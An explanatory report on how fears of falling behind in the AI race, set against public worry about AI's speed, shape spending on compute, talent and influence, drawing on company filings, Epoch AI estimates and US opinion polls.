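# Fear of losing the AI race, and how public and elite attitudes affect the pace of AI development

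## What are the contests over AI resources, and how can attitudes change a technology's pace?

The development of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computer chips, electricity, land and skilled people, and companies and governments compete for all of them. Many of those who lead the competition fear falling behind a rival, while much of the public worries that AI is moving too fast. These fears change the pace of AI development only when somebody acts on them, such as when a board approves a bigger budget, a county refuses a permit, a legislature passes a law or an engineer resigns. Understanding the evidence on whether such actions have sped AI up or slowed it down requires some background on what AI needs and who competes for it.

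Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These are now mainly large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. The companies that build them are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the three inputs that drive progress at the frontier are compute, better algorithms and data.

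### Why compute is scarce

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers also describe compute by the electricity it draws. According to Meta's *Infrastructure Explained* (2026), operations per second measure its speed, and gigawatts measure its scale, meaning how many chips a company can run at once. One gigawatt is about the average electricity use of Seattle.

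Training a recent frontier model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that this would take everyone on Earth about 400 million years at one operation per second each. At OpenAI and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run took less than a quarter of the research budget for compute, and experiments and abandoned models took most of the rest. Labs also need compute for inference, which means running a finished model for its users and takes roughly 100 trillion operations per answer. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving some one billion people. More training compute has so far produced better models, and more compute during inference improves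 the answers too, so a lab has no obvious point at which to stop buying it.

Chip supply cannot increase quickly because very few firms work at each stage of production, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes. Nvidia, Google and others design the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into each chip. The tightest constraint is the supply of this memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor output. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the memory shortage to last at least through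 2027.

AI developers need electricity as well as chips, and a single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts. By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's yearly AI Index. Data centers must also connect to the grid. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though that total includes wind farms, solar parks and batteries as well as data centers. Some American developers burn natural gas on site instead, but gas turbines are now in short supply.

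Land suitable for large data centers is also scarce. The Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The United States has plenty of plots that size, but far fewer with a gigawatt of power nearby and neighbors who will accept a data center. After the cancellation of the Digital Gateway project in Virginia, Hsiao (2026) suggested in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips.

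Skilled AI researchers are scarce because the knowledge they need is hard to write down. This knowledge, which people in the field call the recipe, includes how large to make a model, how to mix its data, and which training methods fail. Researchers learn it by running very large experiments. *From Interns on 5,000 Yuan a Day to Nine-Figure Salaries* (2026), a Chinese news report by Wallstreetcn, says one full experiment costs tens of millions of yuan or more. Few companies can pay for that, so few people get the practice. A recruiter told the reporters that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Recruiters have an interest in making talent sound rare, but the high pay also suggests that it is.

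### The contests for compute, talent and influence

AI firms compete with one another for compute. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind could be ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent from hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centers. Epoch AI estimates that five of these (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute. A lab may therefore rent from a competitor, as Anthropic does from both Google and SpaceX.

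Countries compete for AI chips and the electricity to run them. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American AI data centers may need 30 gigawatts of power by late 2027. That equals about 5% of US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but about 90% of Britain's, so few countries could host an industry of that size.

Data centers also compete with households for electricity. Fortune (2026), citing Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, describes two ways this can raise a family's bill: utilities spread the price of new lines and plants over all customers, and the price of reserve capacity rises when demand outruns supply. The sharpest case is PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. Wholesale power there cost $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier, according to E&E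 News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. AI's share of that rise is disputed. Ostrovsky attributes up to a quarter of it to data centers and notes that some observers blame PJM's own forecasts. Ostrovsky also cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which growing demand was associated with lower average retail prices at the state level, since more customers can share the cost of an existing grid.

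Data centers' water use is also small nationally but can be large locally. In 2023 American agriculture used about 2,000 times as much water as the country's data centers used directly. But AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* points out that one data center can consume as much as a city of 50,000 people, and a national average doesn't show whether a town with a single reservoir has enough. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that residents of Johor, a data center hub in Malaysia, protested over water in February 2026.

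The same firms and states also compete for talent. About 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building team within a year, and roughly 30 of them went to its rival Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Recruits bring knowledge of how their former employer builds models, so each move narrows the gap between the two companies. Universities lose people too. *Silicon Valley Throws Money, China Crosses Fields* (Zhong, 2026) cites a count of more than 80 professors who left American universities for four AI companies. The United States still has the most AI researchers, but Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has dropped 89% since 2017.

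Influence, which is harder to count, means power over the rules for AI and over whose chips and models other people come to depend on. Firms seek it from governments, and governments seek it from one another or try to keep others from having it over them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the 2026 AI Index added a framework for "AI sovereignty", which covers a country's control of its own infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. The commentary connects this with governments' worries about technological autonomy.

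All three contests exist whether or not anyone calls them a race. The race narrative adds the claim that countries, chiefly the United States and China, are competing for AI supremacy and that one of them will win. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, after the two countries had traded first place several times. This close ranking does not establish the race narrative, because it is equally consistent with a rivalry in which the lead keeps changing and nobody ever wins.

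### Three ways to measure pace

Pace means how fast AI capability, compute and use grow. The figures below on capability and compute come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and those on use come from Ostrovsky.

| Sense of pace | Measure | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests | 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| Compute | Operations used to train frontier language models | 5 times a year since 2020 |
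| Compute | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
| Use | Weekly users of ChatGPT | 50 million in 2023, about 1 billion in June 2026 |

Blocking a data center can slow the growth of AI capability without stopping it or slowing adoption. If a county refuses a permit for a data center that a lab expected to open in two years, the lab's new compute is delayed, but its existing models keep gaining users and it keeps improving its next model with the chips it has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year as methods improve, while the physical compute in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold. Together, these trends raise "effective" compute more than tenfold a year. Even if the refusal froze the lab's physical compute completely, its effective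 compute would still triple each year. Over two years, it would grow ninefold instead of the more than hundredfold the lab had expected.

The ninefold figure is too high in one respect, because finding better methods also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 algorithmic advances. Nine needed almost no compute, and the amount needed for the others rose about 2.5-fold a year. In another respect the example is too severe, because no frontier lab depends on a single site. Epoch AI argues that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the top labs, so a lab that loses one building can, for now, outbid someone for space in another.

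Measures of AI development also diverge in practice. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to the later stages of training. The United States has far more private investment in AI than any other country but ranks only 24th in the share of its people who use generative AI, at 28.3%.

### Two opposed effects, and five routes

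Fear of losing to a rival should speed AI up. A company that expects its competitor to buy more chips buys more itself, and a government that expects another country to pull ahead loosens the rules that slow its own industry. Anthropic made this kind of argument in 2025, observing that China had added over 400 gigawatts of power to its grid in a year, while the United States had added several dozen. It proposed speeding up environmental reviews and leasing federal land for data centers, which would avoid state and local zoning.

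Fear of the technology can be expected to slow AI development through refused permits, regulation and restraint inside the labs. People and governments can hold this fear and also fear losing the race. The fear of losing can also lead a government to try to slow a rival through export controls, which limit the sale of chips or equipment abroad.

Both effects also have more ordinary possible explanations. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a company might buy every chip it could find even if it weren't thinking about rivals. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) lists power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles to American data centers, so a project may be late for reasons unrelated to its opponents.

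An attitude can reach the pace of AI by five routes:

- Law: legislatures and agencies can put duties on labs, restrict trade in chips, or remove rules that stand in a builder's way.
- Permits: local and state officials can approve, delay or refuse the buildings, power lines and water supplies that compute needs, or declare a moratorium, a temporary official halt.
- Capital: data centers now cost more than companies can pay from their own funds, so lenders and shareholders who lose confidence can slow construction, as the IEA warns.
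- Labor: researchers are few enough that their decisions to join, leave or refuse a project can change what a lab is able to do.
- Customers: people and businesses can adopt AI or stay away from it, which changes use directly and compute later, through revenue.

Laws and permits can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that this is because large data centers are easy to detect, officials can count chips and keep them from particular buyers, and a handful of suppliers control production. An algorithm has none of these properties, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

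### From an attitude to an effect

Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from their opinion of it. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote on taxes. If that person's electricity bill doubles while a data center is being built nearby, that opinion may count for more in their vote without changing. Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* describes voter anger over power costs in the PJM region, but people can be angry about their bills without having a view on how fast AI should advance.

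Even when attitudes lead to a policy, its effect can fall well short of its aim, as the American controls on chip exports show. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips for four years, changing the rules several times. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The controls also cut Huawei off from TSMC, but Huawei has had its chips made through a separate manufacturing chain, and they accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

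## Why do AI companies and governments fear running short of computing power, talent and influence?

AI companies must decide how much compute to buy two or three years before they know how much they will need. A company that buys too little turns customers away and may train weaker models than its rivals, while one that buys too much pays for chips nobody uses. Alphabet's chief executive has said that buying too little is much worse, and the other large buyers have spent as if they agree. Governments and labs similarly fear losing researchers and depending on someone else's technology.

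### What the largest buyers are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. The expected 2026 total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) show that all four have raised their spending plans since January.

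| Company | 2026 plan as of January | 2026 plan as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft has cut its plan by $5 billion since July because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending could reach a trillion dollars.

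Anthropic rents most of its compute through long-term contracts, which it had to disclose before selling shares to the public. In September 2026, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported a plan to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, mostly under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. By early November the disclosed commitments had reached about $895 billion, and a week later $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), about half of the latest total is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic may not have to pay the full amount, because $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total, nearly a quarter, depends on conditions in the contracts or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic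 reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

### The reasons executives give

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, an analyst asked whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, gave the much-quoted reply that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." He said that if Alphabet did overbuild, the equipment would last a long time and Google could use it elsewhere, whereas failing to be at the front would do far more damage. Investors were unimpressed, and Axios (2024) reported that Alphabet's shares closed 5% lower the next day. Alphabet was heading for about $49 billion of capital spending that year, roughly a quarter of its plan for 2026.

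By February 2026 the worry was more immediate. When an analyst on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* asked Pichai what kept him up at night, he first named compute capacity, which was constrained by power, land and supply chains. He expected Google to be short of capacity all year. In October, Amazon told investors that AI was "a once in a lifetime opportunity." It conceded that spreading the spending over 25 years would have been more convenient, but said the opportunity did not allow for that.

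These statements mix two worries. One is lacking the capacity to serve paying customers, which any growing business might worry about. The other is rivals getting ahead, and only this one is a fear of losing a race. Pichai's remark about being at the front expresses the second worry, but most of what he and Amazon have said in 2026 is about customers.

Pichai's reassurance about overbuilding is less convincing for servers than for buildings. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centers, which last seven to 40 years. A server that sits idle for two years has used up a third of its expected life, while an idle building keeps much of its value. Alphabet's depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing value, rose 38% in 2025 to $21.1 billion.

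Anthropic also fears relying on competitors for computing power. In its prospectus, it warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first when capacity is short, and could learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The first risk is realistic, because Pichai said in October that Google DeepMind's frontier research gets first claim on Google's capacity, even though this can limit cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

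Anthropic is trying to secure computing power through a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and electricity and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing power from them. The first leases commit it to $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Some of this capacity replaces what Anthropic would otherwise have rented from a rival, so the program shows that fear changes whom a lab buys from, but not necessarily how much it buys.

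### How a fear of shortage raises spending

Operations researchers have a standard way to work out how much to buy before demand is known. They call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the day's newspapers before knowing how many will sell. The best amount to buy depends on C<sub>u</sub>, the cost of each unit the buyer turns out to lack, such as the profit on a lost customer, and C<sub>o</sub>, the cost of each unit that sits idle.

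Suppose a lab has already decided to build q units of compute and is considering one more. Let F(q) be the probability that demand turns out to be q or less. If demand is higher than q, the extra unit saves the lab C<sub>u</sub>, and if it isn't, the extra unit wastes C<sub>o</sub>. The lab should keep adding units until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

C<sub>u</sub> × (1 − F(q)) = C<sub>o</sub> × F(q), which gives F(q) = C<sub>u</sub> / (C<sub>u</sub> + C<sub>o</sub>)

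If a missing unit costs four times as much as an idle one, the right-hand side is 4/5, so the lab should build enough to have an 80% chance of meeting all demand.

Suppose a lab thinks its demand in 2028 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15 gigawatts. Its middle forecast is 10, but under the rule it should build 13, the 80th percentile. If its managers become convinced that a shortage would also lose them their place at the frontier, and so treat a missing gigawatt as nine times as bad as an idle one, they should build 14, even though their forecast of demand hasn't changed. Greater uncertainty also raises the amount the lab should build. If the range widens to between 0 and 20 gigawatts, the middle forecast stays at 10, but the 80th percentile rises from 13 to 16.

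The lab that builds 13 gigawatts will have spare capacity four times out of five, and on average 3.2 gigawatts will sit idle. If AI data centers are partly idle in a few years, that alone won't show that their builders were foolish or panicking.

The same rule can also lead a company to limit its purchases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If the trend held, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei said that buying compute on that scale would bankrupt Anthropic if revenue reached only $800 billion or if the growth came a year late. Anthropic therefore chose to buy less than it would need in the best case.

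A lab that considers an idle unit four times as costly as a missing one should build for the 20th percentile, which is only 7 gigawatts in the example. The simple formula assumes that each idle unit costs the same, but a lab with thin reserves may be able to absorb the loss from one idle gigawatt and still go bankrupt if it has five. Alphabet can use spare servers for search or video, so it can afford to order more than Anthropic can, even if both have the same forecast.

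The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what would happen if a competitor bought the trillion dollars of compute anyway. Amodei agreed that the competitor would gain something but thought it might go bankrupt first. He also argued that each extra dollar of training compute improves a model less than the one before. He suggested that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and don't understand the risks they are taking. Amodei has a commercial interest in making Anthropic look prudent, but if he is right, the newsvendor rule describes some buyers better than others.

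### How advance orders can create a shortage

Unlike the newsvendor, who can always get more papers by ordering them the night before, AI companies buy from suppliers who are close to their limits. When one company orders extra in case it needs it, another can be left short.

Suppose chipmakers can supply 100 units next year and three labs need 30 each, so there is enough for everyone. But each lab has heard that the others are ordering early, so each orders 40 to be safe. The suppliers fill the first two orders and have only 20 units left for the third lab, which is now 10 short. The next year, all three labs order earlier and ask for more. In a 1997 paper on the bullwhip effect, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described how buyers who expect rationing inflate their orders, which misleads suppliers about true demand.

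Much about the AI market fits this account. Google now plans its capacity two to three years ahead, and Pichai has said that supply chain lead times are growing. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and similar obligations. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reported that Intel could not ship as many products as customers wanted because it lacked packaging, memory and other parts. But a genuine boom in demand would produce the same long queues, and no company publishes how much of its order is a precaution against shortages.

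AI contracts also differ from the orders in the 1997 paper, which buyers could cancel once supply improved. A lab that can't cancel has to pay for capacity it doesn't need, which should discourage it from exaggerating its needs. However, its rivals may be unable to use that capacity for years.

### Real demand or a bubble?

The simplest explanation for the spending is that customers want the product. Google's cloud revenue was 82% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) credited to strong demand for AI. In the third quarter it was up 103%, at $30.7 billion. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. A compute shortage would directly reduce sales. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explained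 that Anthropic would have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity elsewhere.

Fitzgerald also counts how often executives mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, when they present their results. In October, executives at Amazon and Google didn't mention it. This suggests they justify their budgets to shareholders by pointing to sales, although they might talk differently to their engineers or to a government.

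Some of the demand is circular, however. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it compute and buy its models. When Anthropic reserves capacity because it fears running short, its order helps make a cloud company's sales look strong, which gives that company another reason to build more capacity.

The case that AI spending is a bubble rests mainly on how the companies pay for it. Combined free cash flow at the four largest spenders, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62.4 billion over the year to September, down 70% from a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn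 profit*). Anthropic has less room for error, because the $70.7 billion due over the year to September 2027 is slightly more than the company would take in over that time if quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion.

More efficient AI systems could also leave computing capacity idle. Meta told investors in October that its Muse AI system was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make the system more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If usage grew only fivefold in that time, Meta would need half as much compute to serve it. AI companies are betting that usage will grow faster than efficiency, as it has so far.

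The evidence for 2026 favors the demand explanation, because sellers are still turning business away. It doesn't settle the question for 2028, when much of the capacity now on order will open. Both explanations are compatible with a fear of falling behind. Companies may be buying a great deal because demand is strong, but committing so early and aiming above their own middle forecast out of fear.

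### The contest for researchers

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign shows how a company behaves when it thinks it lacks the right people. After developers received its Llama 4 models poorly in April, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. It then recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple.

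Most of the famous pay figures from that summer are reported offers, and several come from people with a reason to exaggerate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied that they had received one. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesman called that description inaccurate. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years.

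Confirmed figures are much lower than the reported offers. American employers must state a salary when they apply for a foreign worker's visa. In filings that *Business Insider* reviewed in 2025, the highest salary for technical staff was $530,000 at OpenAI and $690,000 at Anthropic. These figures exclude stock and bonuses, which are the most important part of the pay. Leading researchers therefore probably earn well above the salaries in the filings, but nobody outside the companies can say whether their total pay is usually near the reported offers.

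Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, responded to Meta's recruiting by telling staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home, and that the company was reworking its pay. Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers, because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues. Meta froze hiring in its AI division in August and cut about 600 AI jobs in October.

A bidding war for researchers affects the pace of AI less directly than one for chips. Higher chip prices eventually fund new factories, while higher salaries mostly move the same few people between companies, at least until more students have trained. Hiring a researcher from a rival can still help a lagging lab catch up, but it may slow the rival down.

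Governments can also change where researchers work. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the United States. Many foreign engineers use these visas. A frontier lab that already pays researchers several times that sum can afford the charge, but a university or a young company may not be able to. A month later China introduced the K visa, which young scientists and engineers can apply for without an employer.

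China has also tried to keep its researchers from leaving or sharing what they know. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly worried that travelers might reveal secrets, or that US authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Other outlets reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had to hand in their passports. The reports describe private instructions, and no published rule confirms how many people they cover.

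Americans who fear losing AI talent have stronger evidence that fewer researchers are arriving than that many are leaving. Far fewer AI researchers move to the United States than in 2017, and China's own supply is strong. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. But when Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 top Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, they found that 87 still were in 2025.

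### The contest for influence

The United States is far ahead of China in spending on compute, but it still fears losing influence. Chan noted that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. American restrictions on chip sales and a lack of capital hold Chinese labs back. Yet many of these labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own machines. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese cloud companies are also expanding in emerging markets.

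The US government responded by promoting American AI systems abroad. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers. Each package includes chips and data center equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The Department of Commerce chooses which packages can receive diplomatic help and federal financing, such as loans and guarantees. Companies must still obey American export rules. One stated aim of the order is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

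The program offers little to a country that wants to depend on nobody. Chan identified another gap, which is that American labs have less commercial reason than Chinese ones to give strong models away. He suggested that the government offer them financial or other incentives to do so. One clear attraction of a downloaded model for a small state is that its developer can't switch it off during a dispute. The state would still need chips to run it and would have to look elsewhere for improvements if the developer stopped releasing them.

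Several governments have decided to build computing capacity at home. The European Union announced in February 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories," each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In 2024, the Indian government approved a five-year program worth 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.25 billion, that pays part of the cost when Indian researchers and startups rent AI chips. These programs may matter a good deal to a university that would otherwise have no access, but they are tiny compared with what companies are spending. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 averages about as much every two days as India's whole program is worth.

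The Gulf states have more money and cheap energy, and they build on a larger scale. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners plan to use one gigawatt. The same month, Saudi Arabia founded Humain, a state-backed AI company. Both countries rely on American chips and need American permission to import them, so Washington can decide how quickly they fill their data centers. In November 2025 the Department of Commerce let Humain and G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

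## What does the public think about the speed of AI and about beating China?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and most also say it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in it. Both people who want AI to slow down and people who fear losing the race can therefore cite majority support. It is harder to tell whether Americans would put slowing AI or leading in it first, because their answers change with the wording of the question.

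### Is AI moving too fast?

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", by 76% to 54%. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for one party, so Republicans may be about evenly divided.

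Other polls found similar majorities earlier in the year. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, 19% said about right and 16% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, 71% said it was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The pollsters offered different answers, so these figures don't show that opinion rose and then fell. Among people in the Pew survey who had an opinion, 75% said too quickly, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC survey, where almost everyone gave an opinion. People without a firm view may choose "about right" when they have no easy way to say they don't know.

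None of these pollsters asked what speed of AI development people would prefer. A trucker worried about driverless trucks and a parent worried about chatbots can both say AI is moving too fast but want quite different policies. AP-NORC also asked how important six goals should be to the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and nearly as many said this of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Competing with China ranked last. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

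### Does the United States need to lead?

Two surveys seem to disagree about how much Americans care about leading in AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and only 43% called it extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). RAND, a policy research institute, asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% gave a rating of 6 or more. From this, RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025).

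Much of the disagreement comes from where each institute drew the line. Pew's headline figure leaves out the 34% who answered "somewhat important," while RAND's includes everyone above the middle of the scale. The full results look more alike:

| Strength of the answer | Pew, June 2026 | RAND, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest possible | 22% "extremely important" | 37% chose 10 |
| Strong | 43% "extremely" or "very" | 57% chose 8 to 10 |
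| Any clear importance | 77% at least "somewhat" | 72% chose 6 to 10 |
| Little or none | 22% "not too" or "not at all" | 15% chose 0 to 4 |

The two surveys still differ at the top of the scale, and wording could account for some of the difference. RAND defined a 10 as critical to the national interest, which encourages people to think about security, and it asked about using AI as well as developing it. RAND also ran its survey a few months after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a chatbot that topped the American app charts. The surveys have no questions in common, so they can't show whether support for leadership has fallen since then.

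Older people and Republicans care more about leading in AI. In the Pew survey, 56% of people 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. But older voters are also more likely to want AI rules to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 88% of voters 65 and over chose protection, compared with 66% of those under 30, according to Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*.

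Many Americans also think their country is already behind. Pew found that 36% considered China more advanced in developing AI and 12% the United States, while 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. This is more pessimistic than model tests support, since the best American model was slightly ahead in March. Believing that China leads doesn't seem to be what makes people want to win, since men and Republicans are more likely than women and Democrats both to say the United States is ahead and to call its leadership important.

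Americans' beliefs about who leads are also not firm. The British research firm Public First asked Americans a similar question in a poll published the same month as Pew's survey. Futurism reports that 51% said the United States was leading, 24% said China, and 25% didn't know. Pew let people answer that the two countries were equal, but that explains only part of the gap between the polls. Even if everyone who chose "equal" had picked the United States, its share in Pew's survey would have been just 30%.

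Pew also found that 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% expected it to narrow. Democrats and college graduates were the most likely to expect a wider gap.

### When a question forces a choice

People can rate American leadership in AI and strict safety rules as equally important, so pollsters sometimes make them choose. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey that used both kinds of question. In it, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. At least 59% must therefore have given both answers.

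Several other pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) reports the Axios Harris poll, and *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) covers a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) draws on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted April 3–7, 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) covers a September 2026 Politico poll that asked about slowing down.

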